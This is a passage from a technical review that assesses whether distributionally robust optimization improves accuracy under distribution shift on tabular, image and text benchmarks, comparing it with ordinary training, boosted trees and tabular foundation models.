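Gardner and colleagues compared networks trained with robust methods to trees trained in the ordinary way. They acknowledge that they therefore can't tell whether the trees did well because of the kind of model or because of the training. They also limit their claim to commonly used configurations, and don't rule out that a robust method could match XGBoost.

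Trees were also easier to tune. The researchers removed the settings that did badly on every dataset and ranked the rest. Going down the ranking, both overall and worst-group accuracy declined more slowly for trees than for the other methods. On the census income data, a search over 12,000 XGBoost settings took one day on a CPU, while 3,250 training runs of chi-square DRO took 58 days of GPU time. That is about 7 seconds per XGBoost model and 26 minutes per DRO model, with the DRO models running on more expensive hardware.

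The robust networks were also sensitive to the score used to choose among them. When Gardner and colleagues chose the chi-square DRO or Group DRO model with the lowest CVaR loss instead of the one with the highest accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell significantly. XGBoost lost very little. A model can have a low CVaR and still be inaccurate. With log loss, for example, a model that gives the true outcome a probability of 95% for nine people in ten and 5% for the tenth is 90% accurate, but its loss on the worst tenth is 3.0. A model that gives both outcomes a probability of 50% for everyone has a loss of 0.69, so choosing by CVaR over the worst tenth would favour it, even though it is no more accurate than a coin toss.

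Subgroups in these datasets may be an easy test. Liu and colleagues examined five of the eight datasets by training XGBoost on the largest subgroup and testing it on the smallest (for Adult, training on white men and testing on non-white women). They then compared its error with the lowest error that XGBoost could have reached on the smallest subgroup:

$$\text{relative regret}=\frac{\mathbb E_Q[\ell(Y,f_P(X))]}{\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(Y,f(X))]}-1.$$

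Here $f_P$ is the model trained on the source, and the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. If $f_P$ is wrong 20% of the time and the best model for the target is wrong 16% of the time, the regret is 25%. The measured regret was small on all five datasets. A model that learned only from the majority was close to the best available for the minority, so a robust method has little to improve.

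Tree models also do not always have the highest worst-group accuracy. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* reports an average worst-group accuracy over five datasets of 46.0% for XGBoost and 44.7% for an MLP, both trained without a robust objective. The averages are close, but XGBoost leads by 7.3 points on the Adult dataset and trails by 8.2 on the Bank dataset.

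### Fifteen tasks with a new population

The researchers who compared trees with DRO on subgroups then built TableShift, a benchmark whose training data excludes the target population. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* covers 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks and 19 kinds of model. The researchers ran 100 tuning trials for each model on each task and kept the trial with the highest accuracy on source validation data. They report chi-square DRO and CVaR-DRO as a single method, which trains an MLP.

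The table gives accuracy on the target data in per cent. For comparison, the third column gives the accuracy of a model that always predicts the more common outcome in the source data.

| Task | What changes | Same answer for all | MLP | DRO | XGBoost | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in a tutoring system | School | 43.7 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| Low college completion rate | Type of college | 68.9 | 84.5 | 86.2 | 83.0 | 88.5 |
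| Repayment of a home-equity loan | Credit rating | 43.1 | 53.8 | 43.1 | 43.1 | 58.2 |
| Public health insurance | Disability | 36.4 | 61.2 | 64.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 |
| Food stamps | Region | 78.0 | 81.5 | 81.9 | 82.0 | 82.5 |
| Income | Region | 60.2 | 81.3 | 81.8 | 79.2 | 81.4 |
| Unemployment | Education | 94.8 | 96.0 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| Voting | Region | 75.4 | 86.0 | 85.3 | 85.1 | 85.5 |
| High blood lead in children | Poverty | 92.0 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
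| Diabetes | Race | 82.6 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| Hypertension | Body mass index | 41.6 | 58.3 | 41.6 | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Hospital readmission | Source of admission | 50.6 | 61.2 | 57.8 | 60.5 | 61.8 |
| Sepsis | Time in intensive care | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Long stay in intensive care | Type of insurance | 54.4 | 54.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 | 67.4 |
| Death in hospital | Type of insurance | 87.6 | 87.7 | 87.6 | 88.2 | 89.2 |
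| Mean | | 66.8 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 75.7 | 77.7 |

On average, DRO was 1.7 points less accurate than the MLP trained by ERM, but the median difference was zero. The average difference comes from two tasks, hypertension and home-equity loans, where DRO was 16.7 and 10.7 points less accurate and only matched the accuracy of always giving the same answer. Without these two tasks, DRO was 0.2 points more accurate on average.

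For hypertension, DRO's source accuracy is 59.8%, the same as predicting one answer for everyone. The researchers kept the best of 100 trials, so it seems that none of them learned much from the features. That looks more like a failure of training than a result of guarding against the wrong shift.

Several of DRO's gains are also doubtful. The researchers repeated the tuning of five ordinary models on three tasks with new random seeds. On the college task, the MLP's accuracy was 84.5% in the original run and 85.9% in both repeats, which would leave only 0.3 points of DRO's 1.7-point gain. The largest gain, 3.5 points on public health insurance, is harder to attribute to sampling error because the target test set has over 800,000 people, but CatBoost beat the MLP by 7.8 points on that task.

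CatBoost was more accurate than the MLP on 12 of the 15 tasks and less accurate only on voting. Its mean lead was 2.3 points and its median lead 0.6. The other two kinds of boosted tree, XGBoost and LightGBM, were each only about 0.3 points ahead of the MLP on average, with a median difference of zero. The way the researchers chose the targets may partly explain these smaller leads. Where a task had no obvious split, they tried several and kept the one on which tuned XGBoost and LightGBM lost the most accuracy. This could put those two methods at a greater disadvantage than CatBoost.

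In absolute terms, replacing ERM with DRO on the MLP changed target accuracy by a median of 0.4 points. Replacing the MLP with a tree ensemble changed it by 0.6 or 0.7 points, depending on the ensemble. As in WhyShift, changing the base model had the larger effect, but the difference is slight.

### Group and label versions of DRO

Group DRO needs at least two groups in the training data, such as two regions, so the researchers ran it on only nine tasks. On those tasks, it averaged 79.1% target accuracy, compared with 79.5% for the MLP trained with ERM and 81.8% for CatBoost. The researchers' table of averages lists the MLP at 77.4%, below Group DRO, because the MLP's average also includes the tutoring task, where every method did badly.

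In another experiment, the researchers applied Group DRO to three neural networks more elaborate than the MLP on five tasks, giving 15 comparisons with ERM. Group DRO was more accurate in four, less accurate in seven and equal in four, and its accuracy was 0.7 points lower on average. The researchers suggest that Group DRO may help weak networks such as the MLP but not stronger ones. But the matched averages show no sign that it helped the MLP either.

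The researchers tested a version of Group DRO that uses the outcomes as groups, and a method that searches for the worst weighting of the outcomes. The share of people with public health insurance was 22% among those without a disability and 64% among those with one. Yet Group DRO by outcome scored 36.4% on people with a disability, the same as predicting that nobody has public insurance. It averaged 3.2 points below the MLP over the 15 tasks. The other method averaged 0.9 points below the MLP over the 13 tasks on which the researchers could run it.

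The insurance result is odd, because giving both outcomes equal weight should make a model less likely to ignore the rarer one. Tuning by source accuracy may have worked against the objective, since giving the rarer outcome more weight often lowers source accuracy.

### Patients

Seven of the 15 tasks in TableShift concern health. DRO tied with the MLP on four of them and did worse on the other three.

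Some of these ties provide almost no evidence about robustness. In the sepsis task, a model has to predict whether a patient in intensive care will develop sepsis within six hours. This happens in 1.2% of the source records and 7.5% of the target records, so a model that never predicts sepsis is right 92.5% of the time on the target. Every method scored between 92.5% and 92.8%. The results for lead in children's blood have the same problem. Comparing how many cases each model detected at an acceptable rate of false alarms would have been more informative.

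The sepsis data came from two hospitals. The researchers found that training on one hospital and testing on the other caused no loss of accuracy for tuned baseline models, so they instead trained on records from the first 47 hours in intensive care and tested on later ones.

In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used electronic health records to compare DRO and several variations on ordinary training. They measured performance in each patient group as well as in the worst. They also extended DRO so that the user could choose the metric that defines the worst case. Without this choice, DRO may protect the group with the highest loss when doctors care about some other measure.

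They conclude that improving on standard practice for patient subpopulations may require different data, with either a larger effective sample or less noise in the outcome being predicted. This is reasonable for a small group of patients, because Group DRO can give their records more weight but can't add the information that more patients or better measurements would provide.

### Predicting quantities

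All the tasks so far have two possible outcomes. *Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) tested ten training methods, including ERM and Group DRO, on three datasets where the outcome is a number. Two cover the power used by cargo ships, one with simulated data and one with real measurements, and the third covers air temperature. The target data differ from the source data in time and also in wind speed (for the ships) or climate (for air temperature).

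Kolesnikov tried 20 settings for each method, three times over, and chose among them in two ways. One used validation data from source conditions, and the other used data from shifted conditions different from those of the final test. The table gives the mean absolute error on the target, so lower is better.

| Dataset | ERM, shifted validation | Group DRO, shifted validation | ERM, source validation | Group DRO, source validation |
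|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated ship power (kW) | 932 ± 16 | 934 ± 15 | 1,022 ± 12 | 1,000 ± 46 |
| Real ship power (kW) | 1,576 ± 133 | 1,784 ± 63 | 2,253 ± 376 | 2,400 ± 297 |
| Air temperature (°C) | 1.741 ± 0.008 | 1.734 ± 0.016 | 1.803 ± 0.007 | 1.837 ± 0.021 |

Group DRO was slightly better than ERM in two of the six comparisons and worse in four. The only large differences were on the real ship data, where Group DRO's error was 208 kW higher with shifted validation and 147 kW higher with source validation. None of the other eight methods beat ERM by a significant margin across the datasets either.

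The choice of validation data mattered more. On the real ship data, validating on shifted data instead of source data cut ERM's error under shift by 677 kW, or 30%, but raised its error in source conditions from 619 to 996 kW.

Kolesnikov also tried three more complex networks on the real ship data. With ERM and shifted validation, they had higher target errors (1,883 to 2,215 kW) than the plain MLP (1,576 kW). Group DRO increased the error of all four networks by 126 to 410 kW. The choice of network therefore again had a larger effect than the choice between ERM and Group DRO.

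*Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) uses ten tabular datasets, six of them with numerical outcomes. It labels only one, on offers from an online retailer, as having an extreme shift. It labels most of the others as having difficulties such as heavy-tailed outcomes, rare classes or noise. A gain on those would be useful but would not show that DRO helps with a new population. The most direct recent test is still the 2025 revision of the WhyShift paper, which also found that the class of model mattered more than the ambiguity set.

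### Does source accuracy predict target accuracy?

If the most accurate model on the source were also the most accurate on the target, one could choose a base model without knowing anything about the shift. TableShift and WhyShift appear to disagree on whether this is the case. Across all tasks and models in TableShift, the correlation between source and target accuracy is 0.81. In WhyShift, $R^2$ ranges from 0.04 to 0.84 depending on the shift.

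Much of the disagreement comes from what each study correlates. TableShift pools its tasks when it correlates source and target accuracy. Predicting unemployment is easy in both source and target, because few people are unemployed, while predicting hospital readmission is hard in both. Such differences in difficulty are enough to produce a high correlation. Suppose two models score 95% and 96% on the source of an easy task and 92% and 90% on its target, and 65% and 66% on the source of a hard task and 61% and 59% on its target. The pooled correlation is above 0.99, yet on each task the model that does better on the source does worse on the target.

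Liu and colleagues instead fitted a separate line for each shift, which is closer to the choice someone building a model faces. South Dakota fits their finding that the relation is weaker under larger Y|X-shifts. Accuracy in California explained 50% of the variation in accuracy in South Dakota, where they attribute 65% of the loss to a Y|X-shift. It explained only 19% in Puerto Rico, where they attribute 89% of the loss to a Y|X-shift. Bogotá is an exception, with a purely Y|X-shift and an $R^2$ of 0.51. The spread of the configurations also affects $R^2$. If a grid includes some settings that do very badly everywhere, $R^2$ will be high even if source accuracy can't rank the good ones.

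The researchers behind TableShift also report that source accuracy and the change in outcome shares together explain 99% of the variance in target accuracy. They measure the change as the squared difference between the share of positive outcomes in the source and in the target:

$$\Delta_y=(\bar y_{\text{source}}-\bar y_{\text{target}})^2.$$

For public health insurance it is $(0.224-0.636)^2=0.17$, the largest of the 15.

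The 99% is probably too high. Fitting the same regression to the MLP's 15 results gives an $R^2$ of 0.83. We get the published value of 0.993 only if we measure the variation in target accuracy from zero instead of from its mean, as some statistical software does when a regression has no constant term. By that standard, even poor predictions explain most of the variation, because all the accuracies are far above zero.

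Even if the 99% figure were correct, it wouldn't help anyone choose a model, because the change in outcome shares is the same for every model on a given task. The change can help predict how much accuracy a model will lose if we know how common the outcome is in the target.

The two benchmarks also disagree about which kind of shift causes the losses. Liu and colleagues found 169 source-target pairs with a fall of more than 8 points, and in 87% of them Y|X-shift accounted for over half of the fall. The TableShift paper suggests, as an exploratory finding, that X-shift may explain most of the loss not explained by changes in outcome shares. But its measure of Y|X-shift compares a source-trained network's internal responses to source and target inputs. It uses no target outcomes, so it can't detect a change in how the outcome depends on the input. The WhyShift decomposition is better evidence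 on this point because it does use target outcomes.

TableShift's results for individual tasks give a more practical test of choosing a model by its source accuracy. Among the MLP, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, ten tasks had an outright winner on source accuracy, and in six of them the winner also had the highest target accuracy. That is a better record than in WhyShift's highlighted shifts, where the same was true of three out of seven. In three of the four TableShift tasks where the choice was wrong, the chosen model's target accuracy was less than a percentage point below the best of the four models.

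The other mistake, on the home-equity loan task, lowered target accuracy by 15.1 points. The share of people who fell at least 90 days behind rose from 26% in the source to 57% in the target. XGBoost had the highest source accuracy, 74.5% against 72.7% for CatBoost, apparently because it predicted that nobody would fall behind. On the target, XGBoost scored 43.1% and CatBoost scored 58.2%. The source test set had only 278 people, so each accuracy had a standard error of about 2.6 points, and XGBoost's 1.8-point lead was no reason to prefer it. Checking its predictions would have been more useful, because a lender can't use a model that gives every applicant the same answer.

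## Does DRO help when the base model is a tree or a pretrained tabular model?

DRO has helped both kinds of model in tests run by the methods' designers. Single decision trees trained against a set of shifts were more accurate than ordinary ones when similar shifts occurred. DRO raised the worst-group accuracy of TabPFN-3, a tabular foundation model, by more than 20 points on five datasets. When the test data came from a new state, it raised worst-group accuracy by 4 to 8 points and average accuracy across groups by at most one point.

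### Decision trees trained against a set of shifts

Decision trees provide no useful gradient for Wasserstein DRO. Justin, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts*, do without gradients. They search over all trees up to a small depth for the one that classifies the most training examples correctly after the worst permitted changes to the features:

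$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi_d}\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\ \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\{\pi(x_i+\xi_i)=y_i\},\qquad \Xi=\Big\{\xi:\ \sum_i\sum_f \gamma_{if}\,|\xi_{if}|\le\epsilon\Big\}.$$

Here $\pi$ is a tree of depth at most $d$, $\xi_{if}$ is a whole-number change to feature $f$ of example $i$, and $\gamma_{if}$ is the weight on each unit of that change. The budget $\epsilon$ limits the total weighted change across the whole training set, and the outcomes stay fixed. Someone who trusts the ages in a survey but not the answers about working hours can give hours a small weight and ages a large one.

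For a given tree, the worst case is easy to find. The computer finds the smallest change to each person's data that would make the tree misclassify them, then applies these changes from smallest to largest until their total reaches the allowed limit.

Suppose five people work 25, 30, 36, 37 and 41 hours a week, and only the last three have high incomes. A tree that predicts a high income for anyone working more than 35 hours classifies all five correctly. If their hours can change by at most 3 in total, the worst case moves the people on 36 and 37 hours down to 35, and the tree is right about only three. A tree that splits at 33 hours also classifies the original five correctly, but the same total change can cause only one error. The two trees are therefore equally good under ERM, but the second is better under the robust objective.

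When the budget is large, optimising the robust objective can produce a tree that ignores the features. With a budget of 7, no threshold guarantees more than three correct predictions out of five, and a tree with no splits that predicts a high income for everybody does equally well. Justin and colleagues add a small penalty that favours shallower trees when accuracy is equal, so their method would choose the tree with no splits.

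Finding the best tree is much harder than finding the worst case for one tree. The solver picks a tree, finds the permitted changes that lower its accuracy most, adds them as a constraint and picks again. It stops when no permitted change lowers the tree's accuracy below the worst case already covered by the constraints.

Justin and colleagues compared their robust trees with optimal trees that had ordinary regularisation, so both methods used the same base model. Across several public datasets and shifts, the robust trees improved worst-case accuracy by up to 12.48% and average accuracy by up to 4.85%, though typical improvements may be much smaller. These figures also come from cases in which the researchers knew the shift and could set the costs and budget to match it, but they report similar improvements when those settings were somewhat wrong.

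These shifts alter individual answers, as might happen when a survey rewords a question. A move from California to Puerto Rico also changes who is in the data, a change that this set of shifts doesn't represent. And a shallow tree is a weaker base model than a boosted ensemble, so a gain for one is little evidence of a gain for the other.

### Tabular foundation models under shift

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL are pretrained mostly on synthetic tables. They take a new table's labelled training rows as context and keep their weights unchanged, so they usually need no tuning. This makes them convenient base models, but the context rows still come from the source distribution, so a change in the relation between features and outcome can make their predictions less accurate, just as it does with XGBoost.

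*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of these models on three TableShift tasks: home-equity loans, voting, and lead in children's blood. AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 from the source to the target domain, with the largest falls for lead and the smallest for voting. Two of the models needed too much memory to run on the voting data.

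AUROC is a better measure than accuracy for the lead task because high lead levels are rare. For home-equity loans, AUROC may miss part of the problem. It depends only on ranking, so a change in the share of borrowers who fall behind on payments need not affect it, but accuracy can still drop a lot, as XGBoost's did in TableShift.

Models with a higher AUROC on the source tended to have a higher one on the target, as in TableShift. But on home-equity loans, the two versions of TabICL had middling AUROCs on the source and the highest on the target. Loza and colleagues also conclude that pretraining on real tables gives no special robustness. That conclusion is shaky because they count TabFM among the models pretrained on real tables, though they describe it as pretrained on synthetic ones. They ran no boosted trees, so their results can't show whether foundation models handle shifts better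 than XGBoost.

*Beyond IID* (2026) makes that comparison on 142 datasets, testing three foundation models against eight other kinds of model, including XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Some datasets were split at random, some by time, with later data used for testing, and some by group. A grouped split keeps all the records from one hospital together, for example, so that the model is tested on hospitals it has never seen. Testing on a new state is also a grouped split.

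Foundation models were significantly better than everything else on half of the datasets, and at least matched the best alternative on another fifth. In a regression predicting the best foundation model's rank from the properties of each dataset, only having more than 100,000 training rows and using grouped splits had a significant effect. Testing on later data was not a significant disadvantage once the regression controlled for size. Foundation models had looked weak on the datasets with later test data, but 57% of those datasets had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others.

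Foundation models seem to lose their advantage in the setting closest to WhyShift's. The test setup may explain some of this. The researchers tuned the other models and combined several versions of each, but did neither for the foundation models. One of the three foundation models, TabPFN-2.6, also did substantially better on grouped data without the benchmark's standard preprocessing. But four of the ten authors have ties to Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate this weakness. The benchmark scores models mainly by how often one beats another, which doesn't show by how many points their accuracy differs.

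### Adding DRO to a foundation model

In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (October 2026), Kim, Jo and Chae describe DR-TFM, which applies DRO to a foundation model while leaving nearly all of the model unchanged. The main version uses Group DRO but doesn't require anyone to define the groups.

First, the unchanged TabPFN-3 turns each training example into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that summarises it. A clustering algorithm then divides the embeddings for each outcome into clusters. A standard measure of how distinct the clusters are determines their number, which was always two per outcome in the reported results. With two outcomes, this gives four estimated groups, such as two kinds of high earner and two kinds of low earner.

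Next, the program puts 70% of the training examples into the context and keeps 30% for computing losses. TabPFN-3 makes a prediction by comparing the new case with every example in the context. If $u$ is a vector that represents the new case and $k_i$ a vector that represents context example $i$, the attention that the example receives and the predicted probability of outcome $y$ are

$$a_i=\frac{\exp\!\big(k_i^\top(u\odot s(u))\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(k_j^\top(u\odot s(u))\big)},\qquad \Pr(y\mid x)=\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}a_i.$$

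The function $s$ rescales each coordinate of $u$ ($\odot$ is coordinate-wise multiplication). If $s$ gives a larger scale to a coordinate that distinguishes two kinds of people, the prediction for a person depends more on context examples of the same kind.

DR-TFM trains only the small network inside $s$, which has two layers, each with $64\times64$ weights and 64 biases. That is 8,320 parameters in all, or 0.016% of the number in TabPFN-3. DR-TFM uses the usual Group DRO training loop, but with estimated groups instead of predefined ones. After training, it keeps the version with the highest accuracy on the worst estimated group in the validation data.

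In a simulation, two majority groups made up 90% of the training data and two minority groups made up the rest. For the typical minority case, context examples from its own group received 23% of the attention before adaptation and 56% afterwards.

A second version, DR-TFM (MS), divides the context into several clusters, ignoring the outcome, and uses the unchanged model to make a separate set of predictions from each cluster. It then trains the scaling network against the worst mixture of these predictions, while allowing small changes to the embeddings. The ambiguity set therefore includes some uncertainty about how the outcome relates to the input, whereas that of the Group DRO version, DR-TFM (GR), covers only changes in group shares.

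### Gains in worst-group accuracy

Kim, Jo and Chae tested both versions on five datasets: census incomes, a bank's marketing calls, credit-card defaults, online shopping sessions and taxi rides in Mexico City. The only shift in these tests is that the evaluation gives small groups more weight than they had in training. The researchers also used census incomes from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan, first training and testing within each state, then training in one and testing in another.

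Each test group combines one value of an attribute with one outcome, such as women with high incomes. Mean group accuracy weights four such groups equally, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four. The researchers average both measures over several attributes. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Model | Five datasets, mean | Five datasets, worst | Same state, mean | Same state, worst | New state, mean | New state, worst |
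|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP by ERM | 72.14 | 44.67 | 77.90 | 63.74 | 77.17 | 62.63 |
| XGBoost | 72.88 | 46.03 | 79.13 | 66.05 | 78.15 | 64.33 |
| TabICL | 73.56 | 47.52 | 79.62 | 66.75 | 78.25 | 64.52 |
| TabFM | 74.15 | 48.46 | 79.63 | 67.11 | 78.32 | 64.37 |
| TabPFN-3 | 73.75 | 47.94 | 79.64 | 66.80 | 78.15 | 64.17 |
| TabPFN-3 with DR-TFM (GR) | 79.31 | 72.57 | 79.21 | 71.06 | 78.54 | 68.32 |
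| TabPFN-3 with DR-TFM (MS) | 79.12 | 69.31 | 80.00 | 71.16 | 79.15 | 71.89 |

Without DRO, XGBoost and the foundation model TabPFN-3 are almost equally accurate in a new state. Their mean group accuracy is the same, and XGBoost is 0.2 points ahead on the worst group. The next table compares, in percentage points, the gain from DRO on TabPFN-3 with the effect of replacing another base model with TabPFN-3.

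| Change | Five datasets, mean | Five datasets, worst | Same state, mean | Same state, worst | New state, mean | New state, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add DR-TFM (GR) | +5.6 | +24.6 | −0.4 | +4.3 | +0.4 | +4.2 |
| Add DR-TFM (MS) | +5.4 | +21.4 | +0.4 | +4.4 | +1.0 | +7.7 |
| XGBoost to TabPFN-3 | +0.9 | +1.9 | +0.5 | +0.8 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| MLP to TabPFN-3 | +1.6 | +3.3 | +1.7 | +3.1 | +1.0 | +1.5 |

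DRO affected worst-group accuracy more than the choice of base model did, the reverse of the usual result in WhyShift. On the census data, the two affected mean group accuracy by about the same amount.

These results differ from those of earlier studies partly because the groups are defined differently. Gardner and colleagues defined groups by attributes such as race and sex, and found that robust networks did no better than ordinary trees. Here the groups also depend on the outcome, so accuracy among women with high incomes is the share of them that the model correctly identifies as having high incomes. If few women have high incomes, a model trained to maximise overall accuracy will often predict low incomes for those who do, so its accuracy on this group will be poor.

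Improving that figure can lower ordinary accuracy. Suppose 85% of shopping sessions end without a purchase, and a model correctly classifies 95% of those and 60% of the rest. Its ordinary accuracy is 89.8%, and the average of the two groups is 77.5%. If DRO changes the group accuracies to 87% and 85%, their average rises to 86%, but ordinary accuracy falls to 86.7%. Kim, Jo and Chae report only the two group measures, so their gains can't be compared directly with WhyShift's gains in target accuracy.

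### Which part of the method produces the gain?

Any extra training might have improved TabPFN-3, so the most useful control trains the same 8,320 parameters by ERM. Kim, Jo and Chae ran this control on the five datasets. Worst-group accuracy was 47.3% with ERM and 72.6% with DRO, a gain of 25.2 points, and mean group accuracy was 6.0 points higher with DRO. Extra training alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement. But the DRO runs also kept the model that did best on the worst estimated group, while the ERM runs followed the standard fine-tuning procedure, so the 25.2 points may come partly from the selection rule.

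Weighting the two outcomes equally was evidently not enough to match DRO, at least with the training procedure used. Fine-tuning the whole of TabPFN-3 this way gave a worst-group accuracy of only 48.4%, compared with 69.0% for DRO on the whole network. This is some evidence against the possibility that DRO helps mainly by giving rare cases more weight, and that searching for the worst case adds little.

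Balancing the groups was far more effective. Fair-TabICL, which uses the true group labels to choose a balanced context for TabICL, reached 72.0% on the worst group without DRO or any change to the model's weights. DR-TFM (GR) with true group labels reached 73.7%, and an MLP trained by Group DRO reached 71.8%. The base models differ, so the small gaps between these figures don't measure the effect of DRO precisely. Still, giving known groups equal weight seems to achieve most of the improvement, and the main advantage of DR-TFM is that it doesn't need the group labels.

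The estimated groups also matter more than the emphasis on high losses. When the researchers trained the same small network with chi-square DRO instead of Group DRO, its average worst-group accuracy was lower than with ERM for every ambiguity set they tried. They also quote a worst-group accuracy of 47.8% for an MLP trained with chi-square DRO, only 3.2 points above their own MLP trained with ERM. GEORGE, an earlier method that clusters a network's internal representations and then applies Group DRO, raised the MLP's worst-group accuracy to 62.9%.

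DR-TFM (GR) can also lose accuracy because it relies on estimated groups. With eight clusters per outcome instead of two, its worst-group accuracy on the five datasets fell from 72.6% to 61.4%. It also made models trained in Massachusetts worse, lowering worst-group accuracy from 77.0% to 70.9% within the state and from 71.9% to 66.4% in Michigan. With true group labels it reached 76.4% in Michigan, so the researchers suspect that the estimated groups didn't match the ones used in the test. TabPFN-3 was already much more accurate on its worst group in Massachusetts than in the other two states, which left less to gain from DRO.

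The average gains carried over to other foundation models. On the five datasets, DR-TFM (GR) raised worst-group accuracy by 22.2 points for TabPFN-3.5, 21.8 for EXAONE, 18.0 for TabFM and 15.0 for Causilo. In new states, the gains ranged from 2.2 to 7.2 points. Kim, Jo and Chae were testing their own method, and all three transfers between states predict income, so a test by other researchers on more targets would be valuable.

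## Are the gains larger for images and text, where groups are known?

The gains are much larger when measured by worst-group accuracy. In the best-known experiments, on two image datasets and one text dataset, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. When other researchers tuned ERM more thoroughly, Group DRO's mean gain across four datasets was 7 points, and discarding training examples until all groups were the same size gave about three quarters of that gain. On new domains, such as a different hospital or style of picture, Group DRO has shown no consistent advantage over ERM.

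### Birds on the wrong background

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data but doesn't hold in the target. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an image dataset, Waterbirds, that contains one. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds have a water background and 95% of the landbirds have a forest background.

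That gives four groups of very different sizes: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A model that classified these pictures by background alone would be right about 95% of them, but it would get every waterbird on land wrong, so its worst-group accuracy would be zero. Average accuracy would hardly reveal the problem, because Sagawa and colleagues report it with each group weighted by its share of the training data. To measure accuracy on the small groups reliably, they put half of each kind of bird on each background in the validation and test data.

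Waterbirds is a favourable setting for DRO. Group DRO's ambiguity set contains any target distribution that differs from the training data only in how often each bird appears on each background. The bird is visible in every picture, so one model could in principle classify all four groups correctly. In that sense Waterbirds has an X-shift, even though the relation between background and outcome changes. Puerto Rico is harder, because people there had different chances of a high income than people elsewhere with the same recorded features.

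### The original experiments

Sagawa and colleagues used two more datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to decide whether the person has blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men, so a model can do well on average by using gender as a clue. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are much more common in the contradictions. In the smallest group, the second sentence contains such a word but still follows from the first. This group has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

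The image experiments used ResNet-50, a network pretrained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, and the text experiments used BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and training | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
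| Waterbirds, strong weight penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, one pass through the data | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong weight penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, one pass through the data | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, three passes through the data | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

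With standard training, Group DRO gained nothing on CelebA and less than a point on MultiNLI. These networks are large enough to fit almost every training example, including the rare ones. Once the training loss is near zero in every group, there is no worst group left to improve, and the two objectives favour the same models. The networks had still learned the rare groups badly, but the mistakes appeared only on new examples. (Waterbirds is a partial exception. Sagawa and colleagues describe the standard DRO models as no better than ERM, yet their own figures show a gain of 16.9 points there.)

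Regularisation changed this. The penalty on the network's weights was 10,000 times its usual size on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. A network under such a penalty can't fit every training example, so the objective affects which errors remain. ERM left more of them in the rare groups. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 35.7% even on the training data, while Group DRO kept it at 97.5%. Stopping training early had a similar effect. For BERT, only early stopping helped, and stronger penalties left worst-group accuracy the same or lower.

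The differences within a row can mislead. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, Group DRO is 63 points ahead, mostly because ERM did much worse with the penalty than without it. It is fairer to compare the methods when each uses the settings that suit it. Sagawa and colleagues did this in a further search, which also included upweighting, a method that draws training examples from every group equally often. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with Group DRO's effect in percentage points.

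| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO | Gain over ERM | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 | +27.7 | −3.5 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 | +41.1 | −2.0 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 | +11.3 | −1.4 |

Much of DRO's reputation with neural networks comes from these results. Upweighting alone provided most of the gain on the two image datasets, and Group DRO added another 3.4 and 5.6 points. On MultiNLI, upweighting did worse than ERM.

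The tuning was nearly equal, though the search was small. On the image datasets each method had a choice of three penalty strengths and could stop at the best epoch (one pass through the training data). Group DRO had one more setting, a group adjustment that Sagawa and colleagues tried at six values with a single penalty strength. It adds a term to each group's training loss,

$$\max_g\ \left\{\frac1{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\},$$

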